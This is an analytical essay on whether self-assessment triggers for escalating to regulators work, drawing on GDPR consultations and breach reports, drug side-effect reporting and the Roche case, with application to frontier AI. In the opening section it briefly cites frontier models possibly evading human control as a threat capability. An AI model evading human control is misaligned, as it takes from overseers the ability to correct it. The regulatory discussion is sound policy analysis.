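# Do self-assessment triggers for escalating to regulators work? The record in other fields and in frontier AI

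## Self-assessment triggers and how to judge them

A self-assessment trigger requires a firm to go to an authority only if the firm itself judges that some condition holds. For example, a chemical manufacturer may have to write to the government only if it concludes that a study in its files is evidence of a substantial risk. Escalation here means going to the authority under such a trigger, either to inform it or to ask its advice. Such triggers exist in data protection, medicines, environmental review, chemicals and virus research. More recently, lawmakers in California and the European Union have imposed reporting duties on the developers of the most capable AI models.

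Whether firms report when they should depends on who else can see the problem, a claim that the record in other fields can test. Firms seem to report fairly often when the trigger is an event that a patient or customer could also notice. They seldom seem to report when the trigger is a private conclusion that their own safeguards are not good enough, and then it is hard to tell whether the lack of reports means the safeguards are adequate.

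AI is the newest of these fields and the least settled. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) narrowed the term to models that could have abilities that threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They warned that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and conceded that it was unclear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. The leading developers have since set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must apply stronger safeguards. Each company defines these thresholds in its frontier safety framework, a published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws,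 but according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from a US advocacy group, no law yet requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks.

### Why regulators rely on the firm's own judgment

An authority could ask to see every case and decide for itself. Authorities mostly don't, and their reasons are decent ones.

First, the firm knows more than the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a plant's managers know how a production step can go wrong, where their staff and equipment are weak, and when conditions have changed. An inspector would easily miss these things. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, see the same gap between regulators and AI developers, and think it is wider because AI tools vary so much and change so fast.

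Regulators also have few staff for the number of sites they oversee. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, one US rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities and a companion rule covered more than 15,000. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor once a year and examine a single product line. On about half of those visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork.

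Most cases are harmless. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required organizations to notify the regulator of their data processing in general. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR, dropped that requirement. According to GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, lawmakers dropped it because the notices took money and effort without always improving protection, and they wanted the rules to focus on processing likely to carry a high risk. Someone then has to identify the risky cases, and only the firm has looked at all of them.

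Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge a weakness in this argument. If only the firm's own experts can spot a hazard, the firm can keep it to itself.

Coglianese and Lazer named the wider approach management-based regulation. It requires a firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, and usually to carry out the plan, whereas a technology rule prescribes equipment or methods and a performance rule prescribes a result. They think it makes most sense where firms differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all and where the regulator cannot cheaply measure the result. In food safety, one of their cases, US meat, poultry and fish plants must list the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they can control them, and set their own limit for each point. If a reading goes past the limit, the plant has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected product off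 the market.

Such rules have done some good. After the meat and poultry rules took effect, the US Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* roughly 10 to 60 percent less often, depending on the product, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Bennear's 2007 article *Are management-based regulations effective?* had a better design because it could compare the 14 US states that adopted such rules for toxic chemicals with states that did not. Coglianese and Crum cite it as evidence that toxic air pollution fell in the adopting states. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the gains unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to rely mainly on this approach. Coglianese and Crum favor the approach for AI but expect firms to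 produce plans as a formality unless somebody audits them.

A self-assessment trigger adds one duty to this arrangement. Past a certain line, the firm may no longer handle the matter alone.

### The five steps of a trigger

A trigger works only if the firm looks for the risk, measures it, compares the measurement with a threshold and tells the authority, and the authority then acts. To see how each step can fail, suppose a law requires cable-car operators to notify the transport safety authority if they conclude that, even with their safeguards, the main cable has more than a one-in-a-million chance of snapping each year.

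The operator's inspectors examine the outer strands, as the manual tells them to, and the rust is in the core. Nobody has lied, and the authority will never hear of it. Real firms do fail at this step. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of the 44, Coglianese and Lazer report, the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. (The 47 were slightly under 1 percent of the plants the department inspects, so the rate may not hold for the rest.)

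Some of this is carelessness, but a firm can also have a reason not to look. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a one-in-ten chance that a study of its plant will turn up a saving of $1 million, so it will pay up to $100,000, the study's expected value. If the study also has a one-in-ten chance of turning up a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000. The firm then does better not to study its plant, and the public loses whatever the study would have found.

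Suppose the cable-car inspectors do find the rust. They might then make an honest measurement error by testing a length of cable from a stretch that carries little load, and estimate the risk at half its true level.

A better test puts the chance at 1.3 in a million, which is above the threshold. The operator then adds a monthly inspection, assumes it will catch four in ten developing faults, and records a final figure of about 0.8 in a million. That figure may be correct, but it depends on the four-in-ten assumption, which the operator chose and which an outsider who sees only the final figure cannot check.

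If the figure stays above the line, an engineer writes a memo to a manager, who wants to wait until the ski season is over to get a second opinion. The notice doesn't reach the authority until April. Its only cable specialist files it, and the cars keep running. An authority with plenty of people can still fail in this way. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

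Of the five steps, the authority can observe only its own and the arrival of the notice. Everything before that happens inside the firm.

### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what sets them off.

| Kind | It fires when | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual-risk trigger | the firm concludes that its safeguards cannot bring the risk low enough | consulting a regulator before risky data processing |
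| Significance trigger | the firm judges a planned activity or a finding to be serious enough | referring a mine for environmental review; reporting a worrying toxicity study |
| Event trigger | a described event happens | a patient's death; a data breach |
| Measured trigger | a stated quantity passes a number | growth of a modified virus; computing power used to train an AI model |

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the firm has counted its safeguards. The cable-car law and the European Union's GDPR both have residual-risk triggers. Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organization to consult the regulator when its assessment shows that the processing "would result in a high risk in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. Read literally, that wording could cover any risky project, however well protected. ISW Legal's *Article 36 Prior consultation* gives a narrower reading, in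 which the duty applies to a high residual risk that the organization cannot mitigate.

The kinds of trigger overlap more than they appear to in the table. A data breach is an event, but the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, explained that an organization must report one unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and the organization makes that judgment itself. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if, among other things, it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* sets out. It is usually clear that someone has died, but people can argue for years about whether an AI system indirectly led to the death.

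Measured triggers leave the least room for dispute, but the number is only a proxy for what people care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds based on the amount of computation or the number of users "often imperfect but necessary". The firm usually takes the measurement itself, so a measured trigger can still fail if nobody measures or if the firm measures the wrong thing.

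Only a residual-risk trigger strictly means that a company cannot mitigate a risk. A drug company that reports a death admits nothing about its safeguards, and a mining company that refers its project for review may be confident it can protect the local river. This distinction matters a good deal for AI, where the notice a government would most want is that a company cannot make a model safe enough. The records of medicines, environmental review, chemicals and virus research are only rough comparisons for that case. They probably make such a trigger look more effective than it would be, since reporting an event is easier than reporting that one's own protections fall short.

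### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every kind of trigger. Did firms escalate the cases they should have? Did they do it in time? Did the reports contain enough information to be useful? Did the authority act on them?

The questions adapt criteria that the CDC, the US public health agency, published in 2001 for evaluating disease-reporting systems. Those systems have much the same weakness, because a health department that waits for reports learns only what doctors and laboratories send in.

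The CDC guidelines define two measures that can be used to judge a trigger. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that were reported, and low sensitivity means under-reporting. "Predictive value positive" is the share of reports that turned out to be real cases. A low value means over-reporting, which leads staff to spend time investigating reports that aren't real cases. A trigger can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a firm forwards everything to the regulator, it misses no real cases, but the regulator has to do the sorting that the trigger was supposed to spare it.

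How quickly a report must arrive depends on the hazard. The CDC describes a reporting system for *Shigella*, a gut infection, in which officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people, so even a perfectly accurate report was of little use for stopping the spread. A simple first check of whether reports are informative is to count the entries left blank or marked "unknown", but finding out whether the completed entries are true takes a separate study. Outsiders often find it hardest to learn whether the authority acted, because agencies tend to publish how many notices they received and say less about what they did with them.

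A low count of reports isn't enough to tell whether a self-assessment trigger works. Suppose that 500 cable-car operators send in a total of two notices in a year. The authority's files would look the same in three different cases. Only two cables may have been in bad shape. Or 60 may have been, and the operators repaired 58 of them properly, as the law's drafters hoped. Or 50 cables may have been over the reporting threshold all year and 48 operators kept quiet, which makes the sensitivity 2/50, or 4 percent.

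Telling them apart requires what the CDC calls data external to the system. An independent check is any source outside the firm that can show whether a case should have been escalated, such as hospital records or an inspector who cuts open a cable. In Kentucky in 1983, officials solicited reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them, at a cost of about $4,300 in staff time and telephone bills. They found nine cases that the ordinary system would have missed, and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. Without an independent check, a count of reported cases can still show a trend if the share of cases that firms report stays roughly constant, but it cannot show how many cases they left out.

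## Data protection: consulting the regulator about risks that remain

The GDPR has a residual-risk trigger in Article 36 and an event trigger for data breaches in Article 33. Comparing the two is unusually fair because the same organizations owe both duties to the same regulators, and the maximum fine for neglecting either is the same (€10 million, or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is more). Regulators get thousands of breach reports a year but only a handful of consultations about remaining risk.

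### From impact assessment to consultation

Suppose a bus company wants to use facial recognition cameras to catch people who ride without paying. Under Article 35, it must first decide whether the plan is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Processing that always counts as high-risk includes the large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and the large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. The cameras would almost certainly qualify, so the company must write a data protection impact assessment before it switches them on. In the assessment, it must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to passengers, and list the safeguards it plans. If the company has a data protection officer, who monitors its compliance from the inside, it must ask for that officer's advice.

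The company might then promise to delete, within a second, every face that doesn't match a known fare dodger. Whether it must still consult the regulator depends on how one reads "in the absence of measures" in Article 36. Read literally, the phrase means judging the risk as if the company had made no such promise. Almost every assessment would then end in a consultation, because a company only has to write one when its plan is likely to be high-risk.

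Regulators interpret the duty to consult as applying to the risk that remains after safeguards. The UK's regulator, the ICO, tells organizations that the focus is on residual risk and that they need not consult if they have already reduced a high risk. Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives the same interpretation in *Prior Consultation*. The GDPR's preamble supports this reading, since it describes an organization that believes it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. Sweden's regulator, IMY, applies the same test, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*.

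This reading keeps the regulators' workload small, but it leaves the bus company to judge how much risk remains and which further safeguards would cost too much. The Article 29 Working Party tried to clarify the first judgment in its guidelines on impact assessments. Its examples of unacceptable residual risk were consequences that people might never overcome, such as a leak that endangers someone's life or makes them lose their job, but it set no numerical threshold.

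If the company consults, it must give the regulator its assessment and explain the project's purposes, its safeguards and who is responsible for what. Under the text the European Union adopted in 2016, the regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can take another six if the case is complex, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. The ICO decides within ten days whether to accept a case for consultation. It can then say that the organization may go ahead, advise it to add safeguards, or officially warn it that it risks breaking the law. In serious cases the regulator can restrict or ban the project.

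Article 36 probably also discourages organizations from consulting because doing so comes close to reporting themselves for a violation they haven't committed yet. The regulator must give advice when it thinks the plan would break the law, "in particular where the controller has insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". (The controller is the organization that decides why and how to process the data.) An organization that consults has just concluded that it cannot mitigate the risk enough.

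### How often organizations consult

A little over two years after the GDPR began to apply, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, asked authorities across the EU how many requests they had received. Finland reported 90 requests, Croatia 35, Sweden 30 and the United Kingdom 10. Latvia and Iceland had five each and Germany had one. The Polish authority had not given advice on any request. Finland and Sweden together accounted for about 65 percent of the total.

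These numbers are rough. They cover only the authorities that answered, and the German figure may well be incomplete because each German state has its own authority. Newer figures from annual reports are more reliable, and they aren't higher. The table shows them alongside the number of breach reports the same two regulators received. The Dutch figures come from the Dutch regulator's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

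| Country and year | Consultations about remaining risk | Breach reports | Breach reports per consultation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden, 2023 | 16 | 5,961 | 373 |
| Sweden, 2024 | 12 | 6,514 | 543 |
| Sweden, 2025 | 13 | 12,276 | 944 |
| Netherlands, 2023 | 3 | 25,694 | 8,565 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | 5 | 37,839 | 7,568 |

In *Gegevensbescherming*, a yearly review of Dutch data protection law, Barkhuysen, Bastiaans and colleagues (2025) thought three consultations in 2023 was rather few and that the procedure had not really caught on. Unfamiliarity no longer explains the low use, though it might have in 2018. Sweden's 30 early requests average about 13 a year, the same as it received in 2025.

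Even the Swedish figure overstates how often the trigger leads to consultation. Nearly half of the 2025 consultations concerned law enforcement, where a different law imposes wider duties to consult. IMY's *Vägledning om förhandssamråd enligt brottsdatalagen* (2025), its guidance for law enforcement bodies, explains that they must also consult when a type of processing is especially risky in itself, even if they think their safeguards are adequate. Excluding law enforcement leaves about seven consultations that year from all the companies, hospitals, schools and municipalities in a country of ten million people.

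Another paragraph of Article 36 requires governments to consult the regulator whenever they draft legislation that involves processing personal data, regardless of risk. The Dutch regulator counted 87 such reviews in 2023 and 83 in 2024, compared with three and five consultations about remaining risk in those years. Laws are public, so a ministry that skipped this step would have trouble hiding it.

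### Why there are so few

Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that fear keeps organizations from consulting the regulator. In their experience, Polish managers avoid contacting theirs, which has become more willing to impose fines. The law gives managers some reason to worry, because a regulator may respond to a consultation with any of its powers, and the Irish Data Protection Commission warns that these include investigation and enforcement. But Osiej and Czarnecki argue that consulting makes organizations safer, because getting an opinion before starting practically removes the risk that the regulator will condemn the project later.

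I expect that argument to persuade a manager whose project is basically sound. It is weaker when the project is doubtful, because the regulator may forbid something it would otherwise never have noticed.

To test the theory, they compared the number of requests with the number of fines each authority had imposed. Germany had 26 fines and one request, while Finland had five fines and 90 requests, which seems to support the theory. They concede that they have too little data to show cause and effect. A more serious problem is that the pattern reverses when the figures are adjusted for population.

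| Country | Requests | Fines | Requests per million people | Fines per million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | 90 | 5 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 | 14 | 5.6 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Poland | none that led to advice | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each of the three small countries had more fines per person than any of the three large ones, and more requests too. But two fines are enough to put Iceland at the top of the list, so using the same six countries to argue that fines encourage organizations to consult would be no better founded.

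The direction of cause is also unclear. Osiej and Czarnecki point out that frequent consultation might itself keep fines down, because regulators catch problems before they become violations. The authorities may also have counted requests differently. The Polish office had received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" that turned out to be general questions about data protection law. An office that logged every such letter would report more requests than one that logged only valid ones.

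Formal requirements explain some of the Polish result. The office declined to advise on the first request, which arrived in October 2018, because the power of attorney was wrong and some of the required content was missing. But the office had received very few requests of any kind, so paperwork can't be the main reason. Some organizations may also prefer an informal conversation. Data protection officers asked the Dutch regulator 613 questions in 2024, and *Jaarverslag 2024* describes the regulator's staff discussing possible next steps with them, including a formal consultation. Informal questions like these can partly serve the purpose of escalation without being counted as consultations.

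The most favorable explanation is that the law works. The Polish regulator described consultation as a procedure for exceptional situations, in which an organization cannot find a suitable way to protect the data. If an impact assessment prompts most organizations to add safeguards or drop the worst projects, few of them should have anything left to report. Unfortunately, an organization that overrates its safeguards also has nothing to report. (Developers facing environmental review have a similar option when they promise mitigation to avoid a full review.)

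A regulator could separate these cases by taking a random sample of impact assessments that did not lead to a consultation and reassessing the remaining risk. None of the counts above comes with such a check. Organizations don't have to file their assessments with the regulator, so it is hard even to calculate what share of them lead to a consultation. Whistleblower reports provide a partial check. IMY received 80 about data protection in 2025, about six times the number of consultations, though these reports can concern any suspected violation.

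### Two school cases

A Swedish case shows how a weak assessment can fail to trigger consultation. In autumn 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå spent three weeks using face recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. The school board hoped to save teachers time on roll calls, and it had obtained consent. It did not consult the regulator, which learned about the trial from the press.

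In August 2019 the regulator fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €19,000), the first fine in Sweden under the GDPR. The regulator rejected the consent as a legal basis because students depend on their school and cannot freely refuse, and it thought the school could have taken attendance less intrusively. It also found that the board had not properly assessed the risks to the students or the proportionality of the trial, and that the board should have consulted the regulator before starting.

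The board had failed at the first of the five steps, looking for the risk. It had not properly examined what face recognition might do to the students, so it could not conclude that too much risk remained. The regulator could still punish the board for not consulting it, but only because journalists had reported on the trial. A formula that ranks job applicants draws less attention than cameras in a classroom, and might run for years without anyone outside the company asking how it works.

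In the Netherlands, a consultation about schools' use of Google software helped to change the product. The University of Groningen and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences had commissioned an impact assessment of the software, now called Workspace for Education, which includes email, documents and online classrooms. Much of the concern was over metadata, the records of how students and teachers used the software. Google decided for itself how to use these records, and schools could do little to see or limit that use.

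SURF and SIVON, cooperatives that buy technology for Dutch universities and schools, negotiated with Google, but high risks remained, so they took the matter to the Dutch regulator. At the end of May 2021 the regulator advised schools to stop using Google's software if the problems were not resolved before the new school year. About six weeks later the cooperatives announced an agreement. Google accepted the role of a processor, a supplier that handles data on its customers' instructions, and agreed to technical changes and to narrower purposes for using the data. Schools had to adjust some settings themselves.

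It's hard to say how much of this the regulator achieved, because the negotiations had begun before the consultation. Still, the threat that schools across the country might leave at the end of the summer must have helped. The consultation was also late. Article 36 requires one before processing starts, and many schools had already been using the software for years.

The organizations that escalated were Google's customers, and a critical opinion from the regulator strengthened their position against the company. Google would have had much less to gain from telling a regulator that its own product left users at high risk. The case is therefore good evidence that a consultation can lead to real changes, but it gives little reason to expect a developer to ask for one.

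### Breach reports under the same law

Article 33, by contrast, requires an organization to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, and to give reasons if it takes longer. The organization can send what it knows first and add details later. It may leave a breach unreported only if it judges that the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must keep a record of every breach, reported or not, so that the regulator can check its decisions.

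The default after a breach is therefore to report. A hospital that loses a laptop must tell the regulator unless it has a reason not to. But it has to tell the regulator about a risky new database only if it concludes that its own safeguards fall short.

The UK regulator received 12,412 breach reports in 2024/25. Finland's data protection ombudsman, Tietosuojavaltuutettu (2025), counted 7,152 in 2024, and Ireland had 6,521 in 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The ratios in the earlier table don't measure compliance, because breach reports would far outnumber consultations even if every organization obeyed both duties perfectly. People send letters to the wrong address every day, and projects whose risks nobody can reduce are presumably much rarer.

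A single incident can also produce thousands of reports. In 2024 an attack on one Dutch processor led 5,313 of its customers to report a breach, because each was responsible for its own data. The Dutch regulator also lets some organizations report in bulk, and 14,067 of that year's breaches came in that way. Excluding both groups still leaves at least 18,000 reports. Sweden's total nearly doubled in 2025, mainly because of a few large incidents at processors with many customers.

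These chains of suppliers and customers probably make a breach harder to keep quiet. A processor must tell its customers about a breach, and any of them can then alert the regulator. The attackers may reveal it too. IMY describes ransomware groups that copied personal data from Swedish systems and then published it. An organization that hid such a breach would be relying on nobody recognizing the data. By contrast, when a company convinces itself that the risk left in a project is acceptable, its customers and suppliers are not told.

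Organizations may still not report every breach they should. Breaches reported in bulk to the Dutch regulator rose from 5,480 in 2023 to 14,067 in 2024, after the regulator spoke to trade associations and allowed more bulk reporting. The regulator thinks these steps probably caused the increase. If so, some organizations had been leaving out reportable breaches when reporting took more effort, or had begun to report ones they didn't need to, but the totals don't show which.

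Over-reporting is a problem too. Almost half of the Irish breaches in 2025 involved data sent to the wrong recipient, and misdirected letters and emails are also a common cause in the Netherlands. Some of these are serious, for example when a clinic sends test results to a patient's employer, but many are not. In Sweden the average time to close a breach case rose from 42 days in 2024 to 94 days in 2025, and the share closed within 30 days fell from 33 percent to 1 percent. The regulator still opened investigations into several of the largest incidents.

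Consultations get more careful treatment. The Swedish regulator closed its 13 cases from 2025 in 77 days on average and met the legal deadline in all of them. In 2024 the average was 102 days, slightly more than the eight weeks plus six that the law allows, but the regulator again reported meeting every deadline, presumably because the deadline is paused while an organization gathers missing information. The regulator appears able to handle the consultations it gets, but it has little chance to find out how it would cope with several hundred.

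### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Organizations would have to notify the regulator of a data breach only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72. They would report through a single EU entry point that also serves other incident-reporting laws.

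The higher threshold should remove many reports of misdirected mail and give regulators more time for the rest. It would also make the breach duty depend more on the organization's own judgment. At present, an organization that is unsure whether a breach is serious usually has to report it. Under the proposal, the organization could decide that the risk was real but not high, and not report the breach. The regulator would then find out only if it asked for the organization's records or heard about the breach from someone else.

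For impact assessments, the proposal would instead leave organizations less room to decide that they need no assessment. EU-wide lists of which kinds of processing require an assessment and which do not would replace the separate lists that national regulators keep now. A common template and method would make assessments easier to compare. IMY, which had called in January 2025 for a review of the GDPR, wrote in its annual report that it remained to be seen which changes would be adopted. The Commission's proposal does not change the consultation duty in Article 36, so an organization that had completed the new template would still decide for itself whether the remaining risk was high.

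## Medicines: reporting serious side effects

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines in ordinary use. Trials before approval are too small to reveal every rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people will most likely contain no such case, and the company and the regulator will have to learn of the danger from patients after approval. According to a 2004 compliance program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the purpose of monitoring is to find rare, latent or long-term effects that earlier testing missed.

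Companies hear of most serious side effects first, and the law requires them to report these to regulators. This duty is mainly an event trigger, like the GDPR's duty to report a data breach, and it also produces many reports. The FDA received about 640,000 in 2013 (Andrews, 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*). Researchers also know more about how well companies comply than in data protection, because each drug report includes the date the company received its information.

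### One report, from patient to regulator

Suppose a woman taking a new arthritis drug is hospitalized with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, and her doctor phones the manufacturer on March 2. The doctor had no duty to call anyone and could have written to the FDA instead. But the US rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires the manufacturer to tell the FDA about any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, which in this case means by March 17.

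The company decides whether the event is serious, which usually takes little judgment. Death, a life-threatening reaction, a hospital stay, a lasting disability and a birth defect all count. The company has to use more judgment for "important medical events", which fall short of these but could endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent something worse. An example is convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

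An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, a sign in blood tests that the liver is under strain, then hepatic necrosis is still unexpected because it is much more severe. The rule itself gives almost exactly this example. If the label had listed hepatic necrosis, the company could have waited to send the case to the FDA in its periodic report, which is due every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that.

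The manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether its drug caused the liver damage, because the duty to report covers events "whether or not considered drug related". Under the rule, a report is also not an admission that the drug was at fault. This makes reporting much easier than consulting a regulator under Article 36 of the GDPR.

In trials of drugs that are not yet approved, the company's judgment matters more. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to report a serious and unexpected event only if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. One case may be enough if the condition is rare and known to be a typical drug reaction. For common illnesses, the sponsor may have to show that they occur more often among patients on the drug than among the others. The 15 days begin when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies.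 A sponsor that spent two months making up its mind would still have 15 days left, although it also has a general duty to review safety information promptly. For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused, the limit is seven days, counted from when the sponsor first received the information. (Studies of drugs already on sale also leave causation to the company.)

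Other countries set much the same deadline for medicines on sale. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a 2026 comparison of five regulators, found that a 15-day deadline was the most widely shared element of their rules. China also requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a medicine may have caused, even if the details are missing.

Some dangers become visible only across many patients, as when a company pools several old studies and finds too many heart attacks. For such findings, the European Union has a significance trigger, which requires companies to notify the authorities of an emerging safety issue. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* defines this as an issue that the company considers to need the authorities' urgent attention because it could have a major effect on public health or on the balance of a medicine's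 benefits and risks. The company has three working days to notify them. The UK regulator MHRA's *Guidance on pharmacovigilance procedures* sets the same limit and refers companies to the EU definition.

The three-day deadline is short, but it runs from the moment the company establishes that the issue meets the definition. It is much harder for an outsider to find out when a company's scientists became convinced that they had a serious problem than when a doctor phoned about a patient. Regulators have also worried about getting too many of these notices. When the EMA revised the guideline, it clarified the definition so that companies would not fill the system with less urgent information, according to *EudraVigilance*, a summary of the changes for the industry.

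### How many reports arrive late

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), of the University of Minnesota and Stanford, measured how often companies met the US deadline. They took the first report of each case that fell under the 15-day rule between January 2004 and June 2014, more than 1.6 million reports in all, and compared the date the company said it had received the information with the date the FDA received the report. Companies sent 160,383 reports late, or 9.94 percent, and 40,464 of these concerned a patient who had died, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015).

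About half of the late reports arrived within three months. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2 percent of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2 percent took 91 to 180 days, and 2.5 percent took more than 180 days. The last group included about 40,000 reports.

Companies reported 88.3 percent of events involving a death on time, compared with 90.7 percent of other events, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other drugs the patient was taking, who had told the company, and whether the report was electronic or on paper, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. The gap is small, though one would hope companies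 reported deaths more promptly than other events. If they had been equally prompt with both, roughly 8,000 fewer reports would have been late over the ten years.

The researchers offered a benign explanation, that companies may take extra time to verify a death. A researcher at Tufts University also defended some delay, telling BioPharma Dive that speed shouldn't come before accuracy. Verification could well explain a report that arrives on day 25, but it explains a six-month delay less well, because the rule lets a company send what it has and follow up within 15 days of learning more. The FDA does not ask companies to confirm a doctor's account before forwarding it, and the researchers told Andrews that they saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months.

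The researchers also thought their figure for late reports was too low. Companies supply the date of receipt themselves and can enter a later one. They can also classify a serious event as less than serious, which exempts it from the 15-day rule. The FDA had sent companies warning letters about both practices. The 90 percent on-time rate also leaves out reports that companies never sent, so the share of all known events that companies reported on time could be a good deal lower.

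Companies seem to have faced few consequences for reporting late. Rita Redberg, then editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that nobody had disciplined companies for missing the deadline, even though the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval for failures to report. Karaca-Mandic was more cautious about this remedy, and told Psychiatric News that its effect was difficult to predict without knowing the cost of enforcement. Withdrawing a useful drug because its maker reports late would also hurt the patients who take it, which may be why the threat is not very believable.

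### Reports that never arrive

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median under-reporting rate was 94 percent. In the CDC's terms, that is a sensitivity of 6 percent. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets, under-reporting may be as high as 96 percent.

Companies are probably not to blame for most underreporting. If a doctor doesn't think a drug caused a patient's rash, the doctor tells nobody, and the company has nothing to forward. But some companies have withheld what they knew. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a study of drugs whose most serious side effects emerged between 1997 and 2019, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to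 inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx).

The best-documented European case involved neglect by the drug company Roche. The UK regulator inspected Roche in 2012 as part of a routine European program. During the inspection, the company identified some 80,000 reports that it had collected in the United States, including 15,161 reports of deaths, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012). Roche had never checked whether these reports described suspected side effects that it should have passed on to the European authorities.

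The figures sound worse than they are. The reports came from a patient support program that helped Americans with insurance and reimbursement for Roche's medicines. It recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it had to know when to stop shipping drugs and billing insurers. Roche was the world's largest maker of cancer medicines, so many of these patients were already gravely ill. The EMA did not know how many had died of their disease and how many of the treatment. It said Roche had since given a smaller total, which the authorities had not yet verified.

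A further 1.2 million records from the support program of Genentech, Roche's US subsidiary, later led the UK regulator to inspect the company again, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. Roche challenged the handling of these inspections in the High Court and lost in 2015. The 1.2 million and the earlier total both count records that somebody needed to read, not side effects that Roche concealed. The inspectors' other findings from 2012 are more telling because they concern shortcomings in how Roche had assessed and reported about 23,000 suspected reactions from its ordinary reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

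Roche said its staff had not processed the support program's reports in its safety database, so the reports never went to Europe. It told Medical News Today that the authorities might have heard of the side effects in other ways, for example from doctors. A spokesman acknowledged to Fox News that the company had failed to report some events properly, and Roche later said it had accepted all of the inspectors' findings.

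In October 2012, at the European Commission's request, the EMA opened an infringement procedure covering 19 of Roche's medicines. According to CHEManager's *Roche May Face Fines for Lax Drug-Safety Reporting*, it was the first under a regulation that allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual EU turnover. The agency delivered its report in April 2014, and the Commission sent the case back for further inquiry in 2015. EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reports that the agency completed the further inquiry in July 2016. The extra data revealed no important new safety concerns and led to no change in how any of the medicines could be sold. In December 2017, more than five years after the case began, the Commission announced that it had closed it without penalty, according to its *Pharma investigations* (2017). The Commission was satisfied with the steps Roche had taken to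 correct the problems.

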